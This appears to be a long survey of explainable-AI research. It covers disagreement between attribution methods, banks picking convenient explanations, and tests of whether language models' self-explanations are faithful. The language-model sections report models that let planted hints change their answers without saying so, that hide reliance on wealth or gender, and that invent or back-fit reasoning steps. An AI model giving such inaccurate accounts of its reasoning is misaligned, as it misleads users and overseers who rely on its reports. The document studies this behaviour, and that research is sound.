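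Krishna and colleagues applied six methods (LIME, Kernel SHAP, the plain gradient, gradient × input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad) to models trained on four datasets: a table of criminal defendants with 7 features, a table of loan applicants with 20, a set of news articles and a set of photographs. For a neural network trained on the defendant data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for at least some people. For the news articles, rank agreement on the top 11 words was mostly below 0.1. For the photographs, agreement depended on how the image was divided. LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored whole regions, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had one of 0.001.

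Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement may get worse as the number of features grows. But most of these scores would fall with more features even if the methods were equally consistent. If two methods ranked $n$ features at random, their top $k$ would have an average feature agreement of $k/n$ and a rank agreement of $1/n$. For the defendants, with the top 5 of 7 features, chance gives a feature agreement of 0.71. For the news articles, which average about 44 words, it gives a feature agreement of 0.25 and a rank agreement of 0.02. A rank agreement of 0.1 on a news article is therefore poor, but several times better than chance. Rank correlation doesn't have this problem, because random rankings average zero however many features there are, and it shows real disagreement in both kinds of data.

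Some of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. On tabular data, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. For the linear model $2a+b$ with $a=0.1$, $b=3$ and a baseline of zero, the gradient gives 2 to $a$ and 1 to $b$, while integrated gradients gives 0.2 to $a$ and 3 to $b$. Both are right, since $a$ has more effect per unit and $b$ contributes more to this output. Krishna and colleagues also found that disagreement was similar or stronger for neural networks than for logistic regression, and suggest that each method may go wrong in its own way on a complex model. That may well be true, but their scores can't separate such errors from differences in what the methods measure.

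Michael Neely and colleagues had already reported in 2021 that several methods, including LIME, integrated gradients and attention, disagree in how they rank features. A follow-up to Krishna's study, *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), tries to reduce the disagreement by training models for agreement between explanations as well as for accuracy. The developer can choose how much disagreement to accept. This could help a bank that hasn't yet chosen its model, but it doesn't show which explanation of an existing model is right, and two methods that agree may still miss the same things.

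### How practitioners choose

Krishna and colleagues then showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of explanations for the neural network trained on data about defendants and asked which one they would rely on. When the explanations disagreed, participants chose Kernel SHAP 66.7% of the times it was shown and gradient × input only 7.0%. They gave three main reasons. In 33% of cases they thought one method was better in general, for instance because of its theory or more recent paper. In 32% one explanation fitted their intuition better, and in 23% they said that LIME or SHAP suits tabular data.

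Choosing an explanation by intuition means choosing the more plausible one, which is risky when the aim is to learn whether a model does something unexpected. A developer going by which heat map looked most sensible for one of the watermark networks might well pick one that highlighted the bird.

Krishna and colleagues report that 86% of responses about daily work described either an arbitrary rule of thumb or no method at all for settling disagreements. That figure comes from only the 14 people who said they had met the problem in their work. Seven had personal rules, such as using whichever package was easiest to run. Five didn't know what to do, and two suggested measuring fidelity or something similar. Fourteen people are too few for a reliable estimate of the whole profession, but the interviews contain no sign of a standard procedure.

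### When the explainer and the recipient want different things

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) considers cases where the party explaining a model may not want the truth, unlike a data scientist debugging her own model. If a bank refuses a loan and the applicant may sue for discrimination, the bank would like an explanation that gives her nothing to contest. It can usually find one, because plausible explanation methods disagree.

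The bank can choose the explanation method, its settings and the model. Bordt and colleagues trained a linear regression and a random forest on the same medical data. The two models agreed on 94% of test cases, but SHAP could explain the same prediction quite differently depending on the model. With a method like SHAP, the bank can also choose which people to compare the applicant with. In a toy example, this choice moved almost all the attribution from one feature to another. The credit-denial notices discussed earlier depend on a reference profile in the same way. Counterfactuals give the bank even more choice. For a common kind of model trained on the German credit data, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person.

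Other researchers have shown that developers can build a model whose explanations look harmless while the model relies on something else. Bordt and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on such models. An honest developer also has to make every choice they list, so an outsider would struggle to prove that the bank had made any of them in bad faith.

Bordt and colleagues then ask whether an examiner could solve the problem by checking the explanations. To check whether an explanation is related to the model, she must be able to run the model. But then she can test it for discrimination directly, for example by comparing its decisions for men and women on data she chooses, so they conclude that she should ignore the bank's explanations. If she also had the source code, she could rule out deliberate manipulation, but she still couldn't tell which of several reasonable methods gives the correct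 explanation. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg later proved that an examiner who can't run the model may need an impractical number of cases to check the explanations.

Bordt and colleagues go too far when they say that no unique true reason exists for a complicated black box's decision. They may be right that no single attribution is best, but an explanation can still be plainly wrong. In the watermark experiments, for example, a heat map that attributed the prediction to the bird would be wrong.

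A regulator could also take away much of the bank's freedom by prescribing the method, the settings and the reference group in advance. The bank would still have some influence over the result through its choice of model, but it would have to choose the model before it knew which applicants would complain.

The argument about the examiner is stronger, but it doesn't apply to the applicant. She can't run the model, and she may care more about what to change than about whether the bank discriminates. If the bank tells her that 3,000 more in annual income would have got her the loan, and has to honour that, the statement is useful to her even if the bank picked it from a hundred others. The bank can still leave out the counterfactual that would have embarrassed it. So an applicant can reasonably use such an explanation as advice, but a court shouldn't accept it as evidence that the decision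 was fair.

Bordt and colleagues wrote when the European Union's AI Act was still a draft, and they read it as containing no general duty to explain. Article 86 of the final Act includes a right to an explanation, which makes their objection more pressing.

### From the model to the phenomenon

Scientists often explain a model to learn about something other than the model. A biologist who trains a network to predict a disease, for example, hopes that explaining the network will reveal something about the disease. Oh and Jin argue that this kind of inference fails even with a perfectly accurate model and a perfectly faithful explanation.

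Accuracy is measured by comparing a model's predictions with real outcomes, and faithfulness by comparing an explanation with the model. Neither comparison involves the process that produces the outcomes, so neither can show that the model works the same way as that process. Oh and Jin make this argument through three cases, each with a better model than the last.

The first is the COVID-19 detector. Its heat maps faithfully showed that it used both the lung and the side marker, but they did not show which was a genuine sign of disease and which was accidental. Researchers could tell only because they knew where the images came from and what radiologists look for.

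In the second case, the misleading cue holds everywhere. Suppose staff in every hospital anyone can test position sick patients differently from healthy ones. A model that relies on position will then make the same predictions as a model that relies on the disease, and testing at more hospitals will not distinguish them. One sick patient positioned like a healthy person would distinguish them, but by assumption no such patient turns up. Someone has to edit the disease into an image, for example, or find a ward that positions everyone alike. That requires already knowing which part of the image is disease and which is position.

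In the third case, the model agrees with the phenomenon on every possible input but may still work differently inside. For example, a program that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to $n$ one at a time always gives the same output as one that calculates $n(n+1)/2$. If a natural process worked by adding one unit at a time, a faithful account of the second program would describe the process wrongly, and comparing outputs would never reveal the error.

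One reply to Oh and Jin is that a model can give us knowledge simply by being reliable. They accept this for predictions and object only to claims about mechanism. Another reply is that scientists can restrict the model to forms that respect known causes. They accept that this can work, but argue that the knowledge then comes from the scientists who imposed the restriction. They add that the model could still differ from nature in how it carries out each permitted step.

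The third case is less damaging for some explanations than Oh and Jin suggest. They count counterfactual relations as part of a phenomenon's structure. SHAP values and counterfactuals describe how a model's outputs depend on its inputs, and can ignore how the model computes them. If the model matched the world on every input, including inputs that an experimenter had deliberately changed, then a true counterfactual about the model would also be true of the world. Accuracy on collected data doesn't establish such a match. A barometer predicts storms well, but moving its needle doesn't cause one. The obstacle for these explanations is therefore the second case, which an experiment can sometimes overcome. The third case applies in full to explanations of internal workings, such as an account of a network's circuits.

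Oh and Jin broadly accept that scientists do not publish claims about mechanism based on a heat map alone, and they take the usual follow-up experiments as a sign that researchers already know such evidence is not enough. They allow that an explanation can suggest a hypothesis worth testing, if existing theory or other evidence gives some reason to take it seriously. Their conclusion is therefore compatible with good scientific practice, and mainly affects how scientists spend their effort. Once a model and its explanation are reasonably good, scientists will learn more about the mechanism from an experiment on the phenomenon than from a better explanation method.

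### Comparing the fields

In both medicine and climate science, the best method depends on the test. XRAI located disease better than its rivals but failed both randomisation tests, and integrated gradients had the same mixture of strengths and weaknesses on temperature maps. Studies of both news articles and tabular data also found that methods built on similar principles tend to agree. A user who gets matching results from the plain gradient and SmoothGrad therefore learns little more than she would from one of them alone. Comparing methods with different designs is more informative, provided she first works out whether they should agree.

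The size of the features strongly affects how explanation methods perform, and it varies with the data. A method can do well on an enlarged heart and badly on a small nodule in the same X-ray, and two methods that agree about regions of a photograph may disagree about its pixels. Results for a table with seven columns are therefore a poor guide to results for images or text.

Fields also differ in how easily researchers can check a surprising explanation. In an X-ray, they can swap a marker and run the model again, and in a loan application they can edit one number. Hospital records are harder to edit sensibly, a problem that Doctor XAI addresses. Climate scientists can run a simulation with a warmer patch of ocean, but the reliability of the result depends on the simulator.

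## Tests of the explanations language models write about themselves

Instead of using LIME or a heat map, users of a language model can ask it why it gave an answer. The reply, called a self-explanation, is written in ordinary sentences, so it can describe how several factors combined, which a list of numbers can't. But the model generates the explanation the same way it generates any other text, and it need not match the computation behind the answer.

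In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse. Candidate A was a 54-year-old man, intelligent and compassionate, and candidate B was a 26-year-old woman who enjoyed helping people and was good at solving problems. Across 100 trials, the model chose B 74% of the time. Its explanations cited traits, skills and age, but never gender. Most of the tests below can be applied to this question.

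### Explaining after the answer and reasoning before it

Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes systems by whether the answer or the explanation comes first. If the answer comes first, the model draws an answer $\hat y$ from the question $x$, and then writes an explanation $z$ from both:

$$\hat y\sim p(\hat y\mid x),\qquad z\sim p(z\mid x,\hat y).$$

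This explanation is post-hoc in the strictest sense, since the answer already exists and the explanation can't have affected it. In chain-of-thought reasoning the model writes its reasoning $r$ first:

$$r\sim p(r\mid x),\qquad \hat y\sim p(\hat y\mid x,r).$$

When a model writes its reasoning before its answer, the reasoning may help produce the answer. But the question alone may already make one answer likely, and the model may then write reasoning that leads to it. Reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought, usually produce a thinking trace and then a reply to the user. A short justification in that reply is close to a post-hoc explanation.

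Fluency makes an unfaithful explanation harder to notice. A bad heat map sometimes looks like noise, which warns the reader. But like the earlier systems that imitated people's justifications, a language model can explain a hiring choice with the reasons a sensible recruiter would give, whatever determined that choice. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) reports that people find self-explanations convincing, but that it is unclear whether these explanations describe the model accurately. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that asking for an explanation may also change the answer, in which case the user gets an explanation of a different decision.

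Removal tests, which delete highlighted words from the question, don't work directly on free-text explanations because these explanations aren't part of the question. Researchers have had to design other tests.

### Adding a hint to the question

In one common test, a researcher asks the model a question and records its answer, say B for the nurse question. The researcher then asks again with an extra line, such as "A Stanford professor who is an expert in nursing believes the answer is A." If the answer changes to A, the hint presumably caused the change, and the researcher checks whether the explanation mentions the professor. The idea is the same as planting a shortcut in training data, but this test requires no training.

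Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in 2023. They added cues such as a pattern in the position of the correct answers, and found that models followed the cues without mentioning them. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that included it. When further training made the models exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

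Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 multiple-choice questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. One classifier was another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other first searched for telltale phrases such as "the professor said" and passed the remaining cases to a panel of three language models. These are the shares of changed answers for which each classifier found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint:

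| Hint | Answers changed | Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrases, then panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| What the grading system expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without authorization | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The overall rate was 69.7% by Claude Sonnet 4's judgments and 82.6% by the other classifier's. By Claude Sonnet 4's judgments, the rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

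The two classifiers disagree most about the professor, probably because they measure different things. A model might write that the professor favours A, that it will check this for itself, and that it agrees. The phrase search counts any such mention, while the judge may decide that the reasoning doesn't present the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer. A mention is enough for someone watching for outside influence, but not for someone who wants to know what decided the answer. The panel may also have missed some mentions, because it saw only 4,000 characters of each thinking trace, or roughly 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and the median trace from one of the models was 3,818 tokens long.

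Chance may also help explain the low rate for "You chose this answer before". That hint changed the answer to the suggested one in only 11% of runs, compared with 54% for the unauthorized answer key. Models sometimes change their answers when the wording of a question changes, and some of the new answers will match the suggested one by chance. In those cases, an explanation that doesn't mention the hint is correct. Young could estimate how often this happens by replacing the hint with an irrelevant sentence.

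DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, almost twice its score in Chen's. Young suggests that the gap comes from his more explicit hints, a different classifier and possible updates to the model. A percentage from a hint test is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the hints were worded and what counted as a mention. Young also describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Young used only incorrect hints, so models may mention correct hints less often than he found.

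Users who see only a model's reply learn much less than its thinking trace contains. Young searched traces and replies for keywords related to the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the replies. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports similar results for 10,506 cases, which may overlap with Young's. The hint appeared only in the trace in 55.4% of these cases, in both the trace and the reply in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the reply in 0.5%.

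Young interprets the gap as models suppressing what they recognise internally. But a reply is usually a summary that leaves out most of the trace. To show that models suppress hints in particular, a researcher would have to check whether replies omit hints more often than other equally important considerations.

*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) adds a follow-up question about whether the model noticed the hint. Models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of 1,908 trials, but when asked afterwards, they said in 99.4% of cases that they had noticed it. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference, while explicitly instructing them to report hints raised the rate of mentions to 100%. The 20.7% seems to cover all trials, including those in which the hint had no effect and didn't need mentioning. The 99.4% is weak evidence that the models noticed it earlier,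 because the hint was probably still in the conversation when they were asked.

### Does leaving out a hint make an explanation false?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that hint tests treat incomplete explanations as false. A language model produces each answer through a huge number of parallel operations, so a few paragraphs have to leave most of them out. Suppose the professor's opinion makes a model give more weight to candidate A's age and experience. The model then writes about age and experience, and that text leads it to choose A. The explanation omits the professor but may still describe a real part of the process.

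They tested this mainly on three small models. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning failed to mention the hint at least 80% of the time. They then checked whether the reasoning that failed this test had affected the answer at all. In one check, replacing all of the reasoning with an ellipsis changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one.

Another check is to retrain the model to "unlearn" one step of its reasoning and see whether the answer changes. At least half of the testable reasoning texts from Llama-3.2-3B contained a step whose unlearning changed the answer. Sun mentions a later finding that unlearning irrelevant or shuffled text can also have large effects on such scores, so this result is less convincing than the first.

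Their most informative experiment separates two routes by which the hint can act. Let $x$ be the question and $x_h$ the question with the hint. Let $c$ and $c_h$ be the reasoning that the model writes for each, and let $p_h$ be the probability of the hinted answer. Then

$$\text{direct effect}=\mathbb E\,[p_h(x_h,c)-p_h(x,c)],\qquad \text{indirect effect}=\mathbb E\,[p_h(x,c_h)-p_h(x,c)].$$

To measure the indirect effect for the nurse question, they would give the model the question without the professor hint, followed by the reasoning it wrote when the hint was included. If A becomes more likely, the reasoning must carry some of the hint's influence, even though it never mentions the professor. With the professor hint, this effect was clearly different from zero for all three small models on all three datasets. With the metadata hint, which gives the answer, the direct effect was generally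 larger, so the reasoning in that case was closer to a rationalisation.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled 128 responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ responses with the hinted answer would mention the hint. For the professor hint, this chance rose to nearly 90% at $k=16$ for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. For the two other kinds of hint it hardly rose. They see the rise as a sign that the explanations were incomplete rather than unfaithful. But any event with a fixed chance becomes more likely with more attempts. If each response had a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, the chance of at least one mention in 16 responses would be

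$$1-0.87^{16}\approx 0.89.$$

A user normally reads one response, and in this example that response would leave out the professor 87% of the time. The language model used to detect mentions of the hint was also unreliable. When Zaman and Srivastava checked it, only 36% of the responses it flagged mentioned the hint, and it flagged only 31% of all the responses that did.

Their objection refutes the claim that reasoning which omits a hint played no part in the answer, but the omission can still mislead. Someone who reads that the model chose A for her experience will wrongly expect it to choose A without the professor's opinion too. As with the credit-denial notices, whether the explanation is false depends on how the reader interprets it. It may be true if read to mean only that experience was part of the process, but it is false if read as a list of everything that decided the answer.

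It would also help to know when the hint acts. *Thought Branches* (2025) lists several possibilities, such as an early change in how the model frames the question or a slight bias that builds up sentence by sentence. It proposes telling these apart by restarting the model from different points in its reasoning and checking how the final answers change.

### Changing a concept in the question

Hints are artificial additions, so a model may behave differently with them than it does on ordinary questions. Matton and colleagues instead change something already in the question. When they swapped only the genders of two candidates in a question, GPT-3.5 chose candidate A, now a woman, 70% of the time, but its explanations still never mentioned gender.

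Their method turns this comparison into a score. A second language model lists the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages, traits and genders, and writes versions in which one concept is different or missing. The real effect of a concept is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's answers to the altered and original questions. This measure is zero if the proportions of the answers stay the same, and it grows as they move apart. For the gender swap, the figures above give

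$$0.70\ln\frac{0.70}{0.26}+0.30\ln\frac{0.30}{0.74}\approx 0.42.$$

The stated importance of a concept is the share of explanations that present it as an influence. For gender, this share is 0. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two quantities across all concepts in the question.

Another of their questions describes two men helping at a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements while the rich man double-checks the oven temperature, and the model has to say who is "generally incompetent" or choose "undetermined". The table gives each concept's real effect, followed by its stated importance:

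| Concept | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 / 1.00 | 0.03 / 1.00 | 0.03 / 0.55 |
| The event | 0.04 / 0.02 | 0.03 / 0.00 | 0.03 / 0.00 |
| Each man's wealth | 0.28 / 0.02 | 0.64 / 0.00 | 0.03 / 0.10 |
| Faithfulness score | 0.72 | −0.34 | 0.45 |

GPT-4o's answers depended most on the men's wealth, but its explanations never mentioned it. They always cited what the men were doing, which hardly affected the answers. The model nearly always answered "undetermined" and gave the question's ambiguity as its reason. But when the question no longer mentioned wealth, the model often chose the man who asked for help, although the question was just as ambiguous. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training makes the model avoid choosing when a question mentions social identity, and that its explanations hide this.

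We can learn very little about this question from Claude's score of 0.45, which has a 90% interval from −0.18 to 1.00. All three real effects round to 0.03, so they vary too little to show much correlation with stated importance. Matton and colleagues estimate each score partly from the other questions in the dataset, and this score probably depends heavily on them.

The same uncertainty affects the ranking of the models. Over 30 questions about social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56, but the intervals overlap heavily. On 30 medical exam questions, they scored 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34 respectively. On one medical question, the patient's mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer, but Claude's explanations never mentioned it and always cited her vital signs, which had much less effect. All three models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores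 are not a guide to current models.

The test also has trouble with redundant evidence, as in the OR loan model. If a patient has two symptoms and either is enough for the diagnosis, changing one alone leaves the diagnosis the same. Each symptom then has a measured effect of zero, and an explanation that accurately mentions both gets a low score. Matton and colleagues suggest handling correlated concepts by changing several at once.

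A model can also propose the change itself. For the nurse question, a researcher would ask it to edit the description so that its answer would become A, then give it the edited version and check whether it answers A. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) used such self-consistency checks in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* and found that the results depended on the type of explanation, the model and the task. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), larger models were much more likely to propose edits that changed their answers, with a correlation of 0.87 between size and success. Young, by contrast, found almost no relation between a model's size and how often it acknowledged hints.

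A successful edit shows that a change is enough to flip the model's answer, but it doesn't show what produced the original answer. For example, adding that candidate B has no nursing licence might well make the model choose A, but this wouldn't reveal whether gender affected its original choice.

### Predicting the model's other answers

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, point out that hint tests become less useful as models improve, because newer models are less easily swayed. Their alternative is to ask how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. For example, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. The observer then predicts the model's answer for a second patient who differs in one or two features, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share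 of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

$$\text{NSG}=\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}.$$

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions built from real records and moral dilemmas. The observers were five language models, though experiments with people use a similar design. The score is the share of the possible gain in the observers' accuracy that was achieved with the explanations. If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the gain is 10 of a possible 30 points, so the score is one third. Explanations from every model helped, with average scores from 11.0% to 36.5%.

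An explanation could also help simply by giving the observer sensible background on the question. To check this, they replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer:

| Model family | Its own explanations | Another family's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
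| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. The advantage is consistent but small. Explanations from an unrelated model provided between 88% and 95% of the benefit, so most of what the observers learned was how a capable language model tends to judge such cases. The outside models were also explaining their own answers and hadn't seen the other model's answers. An outsider who had studied thousands of those answers, as the builder of a surrogate does, might have done better. Even the remaining advantage doesn't require a model to observe its own processing. A model that gives a lot of weight to age may also tend to write about age, even if it has no record of how it judged this patient.

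Some explanations failed seriously in ways the averages do not show. For the ten models with reported figures, between 5.8% and 15.1% of explanations were "highly misleading", meaning that all five observers predicted the wrong answer after reading them. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. Scores were lowest on the moral dilemmas, at 6.0%, and highest on diabetes, at 42.8%.

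However, the misleading explanations didn't mostly conceal social bias. For predictions of income, they were more common when education or occupation changed between the two questions, but not when sex, race or age did. Some errors were unavoidable, because a model that gives different answers to the same question can't be predicted perfectly. For the two models Mayne and colleagues checked, the highest possible scores were therefore 77.8% and 91.0%, but the actual scores were only about 35%.

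### Comparing the account with the computation

An explanation can predict a model's answers perfectly and still be wrong about how the model reaches them. Anthropic's post *tracing the thoughts of a large language model* gives an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked how it worked out that 36 + 59 is 95, the model described the method taught in school, which adds 6 and 9 and carries the 1. Anthropic's researchers found that it had instead used parallel paths, one that estimated the rough size of the sum and another that determined the last digit exactly, and combined the results. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations written by people, but had to develop its own way of doing it.

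Carrying the 1 is a correct way to add, so anyone who believed this explanation would predict the model's answer to every sum it gets right. The explanation would therefore pass Mayne and colleagues' test even though it describes the wrong procedure. Oh and Jin's two programs, which compute the same total in different ways, illustrate the same problem. The difference in procedure may not matter to a teacher deciding whether to trust the answer, but it does matter to a researcher who wants to know where the method will fail.

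The evidence for what the network does comes from a method described in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers train a more readable replacement for parts of the network, made of 30 million "features" that often correspond to recognisable concepts. For a given prompt, they trace which features influence one another and the output, then test the resulting hypothesis on the original network. For example, the network completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the trace shows an intermediate step for Texas. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the output changed to "Sacramento".

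Anthropic also applied the method to written reasoning. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, its written reasoning matched an intermediate step inside the network, finding the square root of 64. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that the researchers found no trace of. If the user suggested an answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards from it to find steps that would lead to it.

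The cosine result is weaker evidence than the addition result. The researchers found the model using a different procedure from the one it claimed for addition, but for the cosine they only found no sign of the claimed procedure, which their tools could have missed. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the traces capture a small fraction of what the network does. Tracing a short prompt also takes a few hours of human work, so nobody can yet routinely check long reasoning this way.

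Tests that are easier to run would be a good substitute if they all measured the same property. Sun checked whether they do by training models to score better on one test of chain-of-thought faithfulness and then measuring them on others. The improvements did not reliably carry over, even between tests that intervene on the text in similar ways. A developer who trains a model to mention hints therefore can't assume that its reasoning has become more faithful in other respects.

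## Experiments on what explanations do for people

Experiments with people can also give conflicting results, because an explanation can help with one task and be useless or harmful for another. Suppose a hospital's software warns a doctor that a patient may soon have a heart attack, and explains why. The explanation may help her predict the software's output for other patients, or notice when the software is wrong. It may make her own estimate of the risk more accurate. She may also like the explanation and trust the software more. Researchers have often measured one of these four outcomes and drawn conclusions about another.

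### Predicting what the model will do

Prediction is the outcome most closely related to faithfulness, since someone who knows how a model works should be able to predict its outputs. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, noticed that some earlier experiments had explained the same outputs that participants were supposed to predict. Such explanations can reveal the answer. A LIME explanation, for example, includes the model's predicted probability.

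One study tested whether explanations helped people predict a model's outputs. Its participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model judged whether an extract from a film review was positive, and another judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and repeated the predictions. In the counterfactual test, students saw an input, the model's output and an edited version of the input. They predicted the output for the edited version, once without an explanation of the original output and once with one. The model was wrong on half of the inputs, so students could not succeed by giving the answer they thought was true.

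Besides LIME and Anchors, Hase and Bansal tested a "decision boundary" method, which edits the input step by step until the output flips, and a prototype method, which shows a typical example that the model treats as similar. They also tested a combination of all four. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after students saw the explanations. The first two columns group the responses by type of data, and the last two group the same responses by type of test.

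| | Film reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Combination | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only LIME's gain on income records and the prototype method's gain in the counterfactual test were statistically significant. The margins of error were about 8 to 13 points either way, so the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect. It could also have found an effect where there was none. If no method had any effect, at least one of ten independent comparisons would still show at least as strong a result as LIME's about 13% of the time.

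The prototype result is also weak evidence about post-hoc explanations. That method replaces the network's last layer with one that classifies inputs by their similarity to stored examples, so the students were predicting a different model from the original network.

One of the film reviews shows how an explanation can be correct and still not help. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, but rated it negative after "bittersweet" was replaced with "teary" and two other words were changed. The Anchors explanation was that the word "bittersweet" was enough for a positive rating. That may well have been true, but students couldn't use it to predict the rating of a sentence without the word. LIME gave small weights to five words, including the three that changed, so students had no reason to expect the rating to flip. Only 7 of 13 answers were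 correct after students saw explanations. Hase and Bansal conclude that better methods need to distinguish sufficient factors from necessary ones. Shapley values lose this same distinction in the AND and OR loan models.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a much larger experiment on heat maps, with 1,150 participants recruited online. Participants studied photographs with the network's outputs and heat maps, then predicted its outputs for new photographs without maps. Each person saw only one kind of map. This avoids a weakness of designs in which everyone does the round without explanations first, because practice could then account for some of the gain. (Practice probably mattered little in Hase and Bansal's study, where several methods produced almost no gain.)

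They also included a control that most earlier studies lacked. One group saw maps that a program computed without using the network, highlighting whatever stands out to the eye in a photograph. If any colourful map made people pay closer attention, this group would improve too.

The experiment had three scenarios. In one, the network distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In another, it classified leaves, which is hard for people who aren't botanists. The third used ImageNet photographs, half of which the network had misclassified. Each group had 30 people per scenario. These are the shares of outputs that they predicted correctly, averaged over three sessions:

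| Map shown during training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Unrelated to the network | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Plain gradient | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| Gradient × input | 65.7% | 79.6% | 56.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 71.1% | 83.4% | 58.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Occlusion (hides patches in turn) | 74.9% | 82.6% | 55.4% |
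| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

Every real method helped with the huskies and leaves, while the unrelated maps made little difference. This is good evidence that the real methods' maps carried information about the network. But on ImageNet, no method was meaningfully better than having no map, and Grad-CAM went from best to worst.

The likely reason is that a heat map shows which parts of an image influenced the network but not which features of those parts mattered. With the huskies, location is almost enough, because someone who sees several maps highlighting the ground will soon guess that the network is using the snow. But if a network misclassifies a dog and the map highlights the dog's head, the user still doesn't know which feature of the head caused the error. Colin and colleagues found that maps tended to fail when people had trouble telling what feature the network was responding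 to.

### Noticing when the model is wrong

A person who can predict a model's output won't necessarily notice its mistakes, because that also requires knowing the right answer, or at least suspecting that the model's answer is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested the two abilities separately in randomised experiments with 3,800 participants. The models all gave the same outputs, but they differed in the number of input features and in whether participants could see how the model combined them.

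Participants who saw the workings of a model with few features were better at predicting its outputs. But they were no better at following the model when that would have helped them, and seeing the workings made people worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people missed these mistakes because the extra information overloaded them.

These experiments showed people the model itself, not a post-hoc explanation, but the result is relevant to post-hoc explanations because no LIME explanation or heat map can be more faithful than the model's actual formula. If people miss errors even when they can see the formula, making a post-hoc explanation more faithful won't necessarily help them find errors.

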